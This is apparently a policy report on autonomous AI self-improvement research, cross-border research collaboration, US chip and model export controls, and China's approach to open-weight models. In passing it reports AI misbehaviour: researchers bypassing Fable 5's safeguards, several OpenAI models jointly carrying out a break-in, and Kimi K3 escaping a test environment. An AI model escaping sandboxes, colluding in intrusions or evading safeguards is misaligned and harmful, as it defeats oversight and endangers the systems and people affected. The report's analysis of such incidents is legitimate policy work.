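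In the main results, three rounds raised the average mathematics score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights from 42.6 to 49.9, though the abstract gives a slightly smaller gain. In a separate analysis, a fourth round lowered the model's score from 49.1 to 46.5. The share of the Solver's majority answers that were correct fell from 71 per cent in the first round to 42 per cent in the fourth. Wrong answers may not fully explain the decline, because a much smaller model began to get worse when about 71 per cent of its answers were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on its own output loses variety and amplifies its biases.

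The experiments ran on a single server with eight chips, according to SourcePulse's *R-Zero by Chengsong-Huang*. Huang and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, and released the code, so anyone can repeat the loop cheaply. However, the loop breaks down after three rounds, which counts against the strict reading of the third premise.

### Agents that do the research

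In those two projects, people wrote the training procedure and the models supplied the exercises. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) left the procedure to agents as well. The researchers are from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and from Duke, the University of Chicago and Virginia Tech in the United States. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5, each with eight chips, had to turn a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights into a general assistant. Alibaba had pretrained the model but not post-trained it. The agents could use public data but not a stronger model as a teacher, and people gave them no research advice.

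After 104 hours, the model's average on six tests had risen from 15.9 to 67.3, compared with 66.5 for Alibaba's own finished version. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know about, the new model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's 47.9. The campaign cost about $12,000. In the March benchmark, with far less computing power, the best agent had scored less than half as high as the developers' versions.

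Zhou and colleagues found little invention in the logs of 500 jobs. The agents combined known methods and borrowed each other's models. Within an hour, all four agents had settled on the same public collection of worked reasoning, and they rarely checked whether the answers in their data were correct. Stronger models had produced much of that public data, so the ban on teacher models was less strict than it sounds. The finished model could not have replaced Claude as the researcher, and Anthropic could have cut the agents off.

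In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua and the Chinese University of Hong Kong worked on the same problem from opposite assumptions. They gave their agents written workflows and rules drawn from human experience. Each agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H20 chip to improve four small models (two from Alibaba, one from Google and one from Hugging Face). Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on sales to China. Hong Kong has its own courts and trade law, but American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020.

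A project with no foreign members can still cross a border by using a foreign model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), all at Amazon or American universities, trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to propose changes to the design and training of other models. In their example, testing all 25,600 proposals at about 45 chip-hours each would take roughly 1.15 million chip-hours and cost more than $16 million. They instead had a second model predict each proposal's effect from records of past experiments, and periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals to correct the predictor. Without those corrections, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random.

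On tasks it had not trained on, the resulting model's proposals reduced prediction error more, on average, than those of OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. About 39 per cent of its proposals for conventional language models still made results worse, compared with 70 per cent before training. The experiments used small models, but the training taught the skill of judging which experiments are worth running, which a self-improving system would need. American researchers did all of the work except producing the original weights, which came from China.

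### Who counts as the developer

A paper's author list identifies the credited researchers and their employers, but not where the chips were or who started the run. *Athanor*'s project lead lists both ByteDance and Duke as affiliations, and ByteDance has research staff in both the United States and China, so a reader could not tell from the list whether the experiment took place in one country or two.

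A developer-based rule would treat this experiment oddly. ByteDance presumably spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a rule that covered its American operations might apply to a $12,000 experiment on a small model. The rule would not have applied if Duke had done the same work alone. A threshold on computing power would exempt the experiment whether or not ByteDance took part. If each of the 32 chips performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the experiment used at most about 5 × 10^21 operations, well under 1 per cent of what Alibaba probably needed to train the original model. This is far below the one-third share in the EU's guidelines on modified models.

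The sample ban on unapproved rounds of training fits *Athanor* closely, because the agents repeatedly chose the methods, trained the models and judged the results for more than four days. R-Zero is harder to classify because the models choose the questions, but a fixed program decides when each model trains. A defendant could argue that the people who wrote the program, not an AI system, chose how to train.

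*Athanor*'s design suggests one way to find the responsible person. Zhou and colleagues separate the researchers, which are AI agents, from an operator who sets the goal, keeps the machines running and decides when to stop. Every operator command is recorded. A law could require whoever has that role to get a licence, wherever the co-authors live. It would need to specify that the operator must be a person, because the paper also allows an AI agent to fill the role on a person's behalf.

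In the three-country team, nobody has that title. If one of the two US-based members holds the password to the rented chips and starts the agent, the project has a strong link to the United States. If a member in China does so, the Americans may have contributed only ideas and code. American law also punishes people who help commit an offence, but if the statute does not cover the person running the loop, the Americans may not have helped with any offence. The team could weaken the American case by choosing an operator the statute does not cover. Congress could respond by making the assistance itself an offence, as Hawley's bill would for Americans who advance AI within China.

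Anthropic's policy of not selling Claude to subsidiaries of Chinese companies has a similar problem, because a university that collaborates with one of these subsidiaries may be an ordinary customer. To apply the policy to joint projects, Anthropic would have to ask customers about their co-authors.

### What researchers may tell each other

American export law controls both goods and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. But two exclusions apply to nearly everything in these papers.

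The rules don't cover published information, meaning information that anyone can get and is free to pass on, for example from a journal, an open conference or a public website. The exclusion for fundamental research protects unpublished work. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, provided they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The author at Penn State can therefore send a colleague in Beijing an unfinished draft about training methods if the team intends to publish it.

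Companies can use this exclusion too, as long as their researchers are free to publish. Tencent's Seattle laboratory could presumably rely on it for R-Zero. A sponsor may check a draft for trade secrets, but the exclusion does not apply if the sponsor can suppress the results. Neither exclusion covers equipment, so a professor who can lawfully explain a training method may still need a licence to ship the chips it runs on.

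The policy behind the exclusion dates from 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify the work if national security requires control. It binds federal agencies but not Congress, so a statute could depart from it. A later president could also withdraw it.

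Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing a Chinese student controlled plans for making an advanced chip can require the same licence as e-mailing them to Shanghai. Permanent residents of the United States and people with asylum are exempt. This "deemed export" rule matters to AI companies because so many of their researchers come from China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did.

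However, the deemed-export rule has little effect on most self-improvement research, because it applies only to controlled technology and the methods in these papers are public. A foreign student can generally use an advanced chip on an American campus without a licence, because using the chip does not teach the student how to make one.

A team that publishes everything faces less legal risk under export law than a team that shares its results only among its members. Favoring publication makes sense for a theorem, which governments mostly want people to know, but less sense for a training loop if the worry is that anyone might copy it.

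A self-improvement law would probably leave the exclusions intact and forbid unlicensed runs. The two members based in the United States could then legally publish a complete recipe, but they would need a licence to follow it. A ban on publishing the recipe would be much harder to defend in court because the First Amendment protects scientific writing.

### Conditions on money and visas

Governments have more influence over researchers who need public money. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, signed in January 2021, President Trump directed American agencies to require consistent disclosures from the researchers they fund. Applicants must list their positions, other sources of support and any part in foreign talent programmes. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run research security programmes covering matters such as foreign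 travel and cybersecurity. The memorandum does not prohibit joint work with China, but it makes concealing such work risky.

The SAFE Research Act would have gone much further. The version published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required applicants to list five years of research collaborators in "foreign adversary" countries, along with funding, gifts and other support. The list would also have included travel, according to AIP, an association of physics societies. Researchers and universities with ties to "hostile foreign entities" would have had to cut those ties for at least five years before regaining funding, according to COSSA's *Research Community Responds to SAFE Research Act*. Agencies could have granted waivers case by case.

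The House attached the act to its annual defence bill for 2026, but Congress left it out of the final law, AIP reports. More than 750 scholars had signed a letter against the act, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Congress also dropped a proposal to bar leaders of defence research projects from working with certain foreign entities for three years, AIP notes.

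A narrower measure survived. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes it as restricting defence funding if a researcher receives support from an institution on the "1286 list", a Pentagon list of foreign institutions that it considers a security risk. Another bill, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act, would stop anyone with federal research money from collaborating with organisations on any of several government lists. According to BillTrack50's summary, the ban covers co-authored publications. If an author's institution were on one of those lists, American researchers who co-wrote a paper like *Absolute Zero* could lose their grants.

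Visa restrictions are a less precise tool. A proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy from entering the United States on student and exchange visas. It could keep a researcher out of an American laboratory, but they could still join the laboratory's project by video call from Beijing.

Other governments mix similar measures:

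- **Canada** has refused federal grants since 2024 for work that advances a listed sensitive technology, including AI, if a researcher on the grant is affiliated with or supported by one of about a hundred named foreign institutions.
- **Britain** requires many foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects to get a security clearance. It can also block transfers of intellectual property, and in 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company.
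- **The European Union** adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security in 2024. Its export rules, like the American ones, exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research.
- **China** requires researchers to deposit data from government-funded work with their own institution before submitting it to a foreign journal, and its rules on technology exports can cover cooperation as well as sales.

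None of the funding conditions would affect the three-country team if its members paid for the chips themselves. Their employers might still object, because a university with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants has good reason to avoid even a small breach.

### Less joint work, but far from none

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak of international collaboration to 2017–2021 and call the years since 2022 a period of "strategic bifurcation". Marina Zhang told The Wire China that the share of papers Chinese and American researchers write together has fallen in recent years (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026).

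Researchers at American and Chinese institutions still write a considerable number of papers together. WIRED counted 141 such papers among 5,290 at NeurIPS 2025, compared with 134 among 4,497 a year earlier. Their share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent even though their number rose slightly, because the total grew faster. Two years of data from one conference cannot establish a trend.

Counts of co-authored papers also miss much of the exchange. The WIRED article *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. A table of co-authors would list Lin and colleagues' project as purely American, although they trained a Chinese model.

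American institutions also have less power to set terms than they once did. The Wire China reports that authors based in China wrote 40 per cent of the 40,000 articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the 2020 figure. A scientist on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026 wrote on a Chinese social network, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

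Earlier restrictions give some idea of what tighter ones might do. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019, and that more of them went to other English-speaking countries. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. Researchers in China cited American work less, but their productivity did not fall on average.

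Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, found more damage on the Chinese side. They studied the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and led to the prosecution of several academics. The average quality of publications fell among Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans, especially among the most productive of these Chinese researchers.

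The two results are compatible, because an average over all researchers in China can hide losses among those with American partners. But both studies cover science in general. AI researchers can download a foreign team's weights and code, so losing a co-author may hurt them less than it hurts a biologist who needs a shared laboratory.

### Security and visibility

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and introduced the SAFE Research Act, bases his case on his own investigations. According to AIP, these covered Pentagon-funded work with Chinese partners, joint institutes with ties to the Chinese military, and federal money for Chinese graduate students. His argument is most plausible when applied to skill. Papers leave out much of what researchers learn, such as which failures to expect and how to keep a long run stable, and researchers pass this on by working together.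 If autonomous training loops become dangerous, a joint project could teach a rival more about running them than the published paper would.

The Association of American Universities objects to the act's breadth. It argues that the disclosures would go well beyond existing law and discourage legitimate work. It also argues that it is unclear how the government would use data on gifts of any value, conferences, mentoring and personal travel. A rule that covered so many harmless contacts could also make the ones that matter harder to find.

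Joint work also benefits security. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, told WIRED that the two countries' AI sectors are "inextricably enmeshed" and that both gain from it. In self-improvement research, both sides can learn where the loops fail. Safety researchers in either country can use the findings on R-Zero's decline after three rounds, the Llama model's alarming remark and the careless data checks in *Athanor*. Co-authors can also judge whether a partner's claims are plausible, which is hard to do from the finished model alone.

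The models in these joint projects mostly have fewer than 15 billion weights, and none of the papers reveals what ByteDance or Tencent does with its largest clusters. An American official who read all the papers would learn a good deal about Chinese academic methods but little about how close a Chinese company is to automating its own research.

A ban on co-authorship would leave published methods available. Tsinghua could publish work like *Absolute Zero* without Penn State, and the three-country team could still download the code. The ban would mainly stop researchers from sharing unwritten skills, which is a real gain if the Chinese partners are the ones learning. But most of the *Absolute Zero* team was in Beijing, and its two members at Penn State may have learned as much as they taught.

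## American export controls and bans on foreign models

Most American measures against the spread of AI restrict products, unlike rules on joint research, which restrict people. These measures do different things, though politicians often treat them as one policy. Export controls on chips and closed weights limit what leaves the country. Access controls limit who may use a model that stays on an American server. Import restrictions would limit Americans' use of foreign models, especially Chinese ones.

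The fifth premise of the gap argument is that only measures with a longer reach can close the gap. Each could stop an autonomous training loop abroad, delay it, or shift it to other models and machines.

### Closed weights and control number 4E091

Besides licensing chips worldwide, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control on model weights. BIS limited this control to "certain advanced closed-weight" models, which it listed as item 4E091 on its list of controlled items. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, and a company would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries.

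The control excluded published weights, which Gomes calls the open-weight paradox. A company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Dubai, but would not have needed one to post them for the whole world. The exclusion was practical, since a licence is pointless once anyone can download the file. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, so every stronger open release, including Chinese ones, would have reduced the number of American models under control.

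Companies had 120 days to comply. Just before that period ended in May 2025, BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it formally, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The control on weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, until the remote-access rule of November 2026 removed it.

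Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, it would not have affected a Chinese developer that trained its own weights. It might have hindered an American laboratory from moving its best model to a foreign subsidiary and running a self-improvement loop there, although the rule had exemptions for American companies' operations in many countries. It would mainly have stopped companies from selling or handing over the weights of leading closed models, which American companies rarely want to do.

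### Chips after the H200 decision

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, President Trump relaxed the policy for Nvidia's H200. Until then, the default at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to refuse licences for the chip. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. BIS decides case by case, an outside laboratory in the United States tests the chips before export, shipments to China cannot exceed half of Nvidia's domestic sales, and the US Treasury collects a 25 per cent tariff.

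Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips for 2026. According to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. One obstacle was that Beijing reportedly intended to approve purchases only in exceptional cases. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 880,000 of them could reach 10^25 operations in about eight hours.

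Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China. Three bills on chips are not yet law, but in early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to put them into the defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues, writing a few days earlier, described the ban as permanent, so the final text will matter. The version that a House committee advanced in January would also have given Congress 30 days to review and potentially block each export licence, as it can with arms sales.
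- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require exported chips to carry a means of tracking their location or keeping an inventory of them.
- **The Match Act** concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on those countries' companies directly. A late change lets companies such as the Dutch firm ASML go on servicing restricted machines in China if they get American permission.

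The Match Act would take longest to have an effect but could matter most for a rule on self-improvement. A ban on selling chips becomes less effective as China learns to make its own, whereas a ban on chipmaking equipment slows that learning. The act depends on foreign governments tolerating American orders to their companies, such as ASML, which expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year.

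### What scarce chips have done to Chinese developers

Chinese developers have complained of a shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. The orders for two million H200s and the training runs in South-East Asia also suggest that Chinese companies want more chips than they have.

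Nobody appears to have measured how long the controls have delayed them, but ChinaTalk's estimate that the leading American laboratories have 16 times as much computing power allows a rough calculation. If the computing power behind the best models grew fourfold a year and nothing else mattered, a developer with a sixteenth of it would be two years behind. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, effective computing power would grow twelvefold a year, and the delay would be ln 16 / ln 12 years, or about 13 months.

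Epoch's average lag of four months is much shorter than either figure. The comparison is crude, because the 16-fold gap concerns whole companies rather than single training runs, and public tests may make open models look better than they are. But Chinese developers seem to make up for most of the shortage in other ways. If one of those ways is following American methods closely, chips would matter more once Chinese developers had nobody ahead of them to follow.

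Gains in efficiency can also weaken export controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but argues that laboratories such as DeepSeek have adapted. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) notes that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and suggests that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheaper and more open set of tools.

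The gap did narrow, but that is weak evidence of that cause. It might have closed faster without the controls, and American companies also had good reason to want cheaper models. A chip shortage is also not the only explanation for open release. Uren reports that Zixuan Li, a product director at Zhipu, told ChinaTalk that companies publish weights to contribute to research and win acceptance abroad. A shortage could still encourage publication, because a company that cannot serve all its users can let others run the model on their own machines.

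If the pressure to economise did produce cheaper ways to train models, any developer that published one lowered the cost for everyone, including people running small training loops. The controls could then slow large Chinese laboratories while helping the three-country team.

Beijing's attitude to the H200 can also be read in different ways. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a country racing to build the best models above all else would not discourage its companies from buying the better chip. China may instead be planning for a longer race and prefer losing some time now to depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Either way, offering chips gives Washington less bargaining power if Beijing does not want its companies to accept them.

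### Who may use an American model

On 12 June 2026, the US government used export law to control access to an AI model for the first time. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. The government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

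The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was testing a claim against its own product, but if the result is right, the order withdrew an ability that foreigners could still get from a Chinese company.

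On 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Access returned the next day.

The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and BIS's power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use an item. The second power applies to named countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered nationals of every country. The order also departed from BIS's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which did not treat remote use of software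 as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a customer can distil the model. But under export law, giving a finished program to a foreign colleague in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously work out much of the source code from it. By analogy, a chatbot's answer should not count as an export of the chatbot merely because distillation is possible.

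In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of the House asked the department whether it had followed the required interagency and public notice process. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. A future order against using a model for foreign training loops would face the same objections unless Congress passed a law like the Remote Access Security Act.

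Anthropic withdrew the models the same day the order was issued, but nobody could withdraw weights that had already been downloaded. A similar order could stop a foreign team from using Fable as the agent in its training loop, but the team could continue the loop with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which trained small models almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in the November experiments. How much the team would lose by switching depends on how far Fable is ahead.

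The day after the order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could download it and run it themselves. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this and two other launches that month as responses to American policy. Zhipu must have trained the model before the order, so the order could have influenced at most the timing and marketing of the release. The order plausibly also reduced trust in American models more broadly, since foreign companies learned that one could become unavailable without notice, but the only evidence for this is a few announcements.

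Bans by nationality also slow American developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad. A ban would affect a smaller share, because it would not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. The delay to developers might be an advantage for someone who wants to slow self-improvement in America, though excluding researchers by nationality is an odd way to achieve that.

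### Keeping Chinese models out

The US government has repeatedly considered restricting Chinese models but has no general ban. The Commerce Department drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open-source models in the summer of 2025 and dropped them, partly because some officials feared that regulation would slow innovation. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*, relaying Axios, reports that officials also discussed putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, issuing a security warning, and using an executive order to let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for failures.

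These ideas returned after Kimi K3 appeared in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" as a response to distillation. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any of the open-weight developers to the Entity List for distillation. In November, officials were considering a milder plan to require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

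Federal and state bans already limit government use of foreign AI. The defence act for 2026 adds prohibitions on acquiring certain foreign AI, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. These measures protect official data and networks but do not prevent a private company or a university from downloading a model. A ban on the DeepSeek app also has little effect on people who run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers.

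#### The legal powers

Adding Kimi's developer to the Entity List would not by itself make it illegal to download Kimi, because the list requires licences for what Americans send to a listed company, not for what they receive. The Hindustan Times article suggests that companies would probably need a licence to use a listed laboratory's technology, which seems to overstate the list's legal effect. Banks and cloud companies might still avoid the models, and sellers of chips and software would have to stop supplying the laboratory.

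Executive Order 13873, which President Trump issued in 2019, is a closer fit. It lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries. In 2024 the department used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A similar order could presumably bar American cloud companies from offering a named Chinese model, and perhaps ban its use as well.

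The order is based on an emergency-powers statute that bars the president from restricting the import or export of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on this bar in 2020 to block restrictions on TikTok. The Harvard essay raises the possibility that Fable and its outputs are informational materials, and a person who wanted to download Kimi could make the same argument. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as informational materials. Treasury sanctions under the same statute would face the same obstacle.

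Congress could pass a new law to restrict foreign models. Senator Hawley's bill would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. A court would then have to consider whether the ban violated the First Amendment. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political publications from abroad, and in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It is less clear that the same protection covers model weights, because people don't read them to learn their author's ideas.

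The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But the Court relied on the danger that the app would send Americans' data to China, and a model running on an American company's server need not send anything to its developer. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. A law against unlicensed training loops on any model, foreign or American, would be easier to defend because it would regulate what people do with models rather than which models they may receive.

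#### The practical objections

A ban on Chinese models would have to define which models count as Chinese. Developers have built more than 200,000 models on Qwen alone, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. If the ban covered only Alibaba's original models, the three-country team could use a derivative made in Brazil. Extending the ban to every derivative might leave thousands of American companies unsure whether they were breaking the law.

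Restrictions also hinder security work. Uren reports that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, helped Hugging Face analyse the break-in that several OpenAI models had carried out together, working through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Hugging Face could also keep its sensitive data on its own machines. An exception for security work could solve this problem if companies could get permission during an attack.

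Softer pressure might achieve much of what a ban would. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball's prediction that officials would create just enough legal uncertainty to scare off regulated companies such as banks, but not so much that the largest cloud companies stopped hosting Chinese models, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier providers". That concern is especially relevant to training loops, since large American cloud companies keep customer records that prosecutors can demand.

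Ball also called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. If he is right, an import ban that kept out cheap Chinese models would increase American laboratories' revenue and speed up the development that a self-improvement rule is meant to slow. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* disputes Ball's claim, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value.

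Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but supports holding their developers to the same risk-reduction requirements as developers of closed models. This approach is fairer than a test of nationality. Its weakness is enforcement, because the United States could make OpenAI carry out a review before publishing weights but could not make Moonshot do so.

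An import ban would bind only the team's two members in the United States. They could switch to an American open-weight model or leave the project, and the other three could keep using Kimi. A Chinese laboratory could continue its self-improvement loop without moving it. The ban might make publishing models less beneficial for a developer whose main audience was American, but projects in many countries, including the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think, build on Chinese models.

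### How far to rely on chips

Chip controls have the best chance of any of these measures of delaying a powerful self-improvement loop abroad. They apply regardless of where a model's weights came from or whether anyone has published them, and they do not need Beijing's consent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication if they act at the right chokepoints. Chip production is a better chokepoint than any website that hosts weights, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

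Self-improvement could make the controls more effective. If AI agents can do the work of thousands of researchers, ideas and labour will be plentiful, and a laboratory's progress may depend mainly on how many experiments its chips can run. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the chips would then be at a greater disadvantage than it is today. Chip controls would also make a domestic rule more useful. If a Chinese developer advances on its own, an American waiting period can delay the frontier only for as long as that developer is behind. Each month that a chip shortage added to its lag would let American legislators extend the delay by a month.

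The first argument against export controls is that, in the long run, they encourage foreign companies to do without American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He fears the same for chips, and says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He gives no source for the figures, and Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia chips presumably also helped Huawei. Still, American chip controls stop constraining a laboratory once it no longer needs American technology.

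The stronger objection here is that self-improvement experiments can run on few chips. The *Athanor* experiment, in which agents trained a general assistant, used 32 chips for 104 hours. One per cent of Huawei's reported shipments in those six months would be 5,720 chips, enough to run nearly 180 such experiments at once, though each would probably take longer on Huawei's chips. A control that kept 99 per cent of advanced chips out of China would greatly restrict a laboratory trying to build a frontier model, but anyone running small self-improvement loops could continue.

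Chip controls restrict chatbots and medical research as much as autonomous training. They stay in place even if a foreign laboratory adopts every safeguard American regulators want, so they give it no reason to adopt any. A government could offer chips in exchange for limits on autonomous training, but it would need a way to check compliance.

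## China's controls on releasing its own models

Chinese law can restrict weights that a Chinese company decides to publish, which American law can do little about. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that Beijing could stop its companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not consider the risks of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 unacceptable. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed licences for exporting China's most advanced models and promised automatic licences for developers who publish their work.

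### Reasons for openness

Releasing open-weight models partly makes up for China's scarce computing power. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has 5 per cent of America's computing power and is two years behind. When a Chinese company publishes a model, developers elsewhere improve it at their own expense. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their hardware to the weights, which helps them compete with Nvidia's software.

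Open models also give China influence abroad. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and China uses it to offer developing countries access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. According to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), the government counts more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models, though downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model.

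Another reason is sovereignty. Chinese ministries, banks and military units that have the weights on their own machines can run a model offline on classified data, and no supplier can cut them off. This doesn't require giving foreigners the weights, but a developer that lets every Chinese factory download a model freely can hardly keep it from everyone else.

President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in July that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a final decision, but Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. In the second of his speech's four points, Xi called for security and controllability, and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. His phrase for openness also dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

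### Reasons for limits

The most immediate risk is cyberattacks. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

Chinese officials may still think the added danger is small. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has it, already has better models. This argument is weaker for a skilled criminal group, since one rented server may be enough to run K3 as an agent. Webster adds that attackers need expertise and a motive as well as a model. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown,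 because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise.

Officials also want to protect Chinese know-how. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At those meetings, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

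Chinese legal scholars have proposed "tiered governance", in which the rules depend on how sensitive a model is. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would only have to file basic open-source technology with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology that affects national security would generally stay closed.

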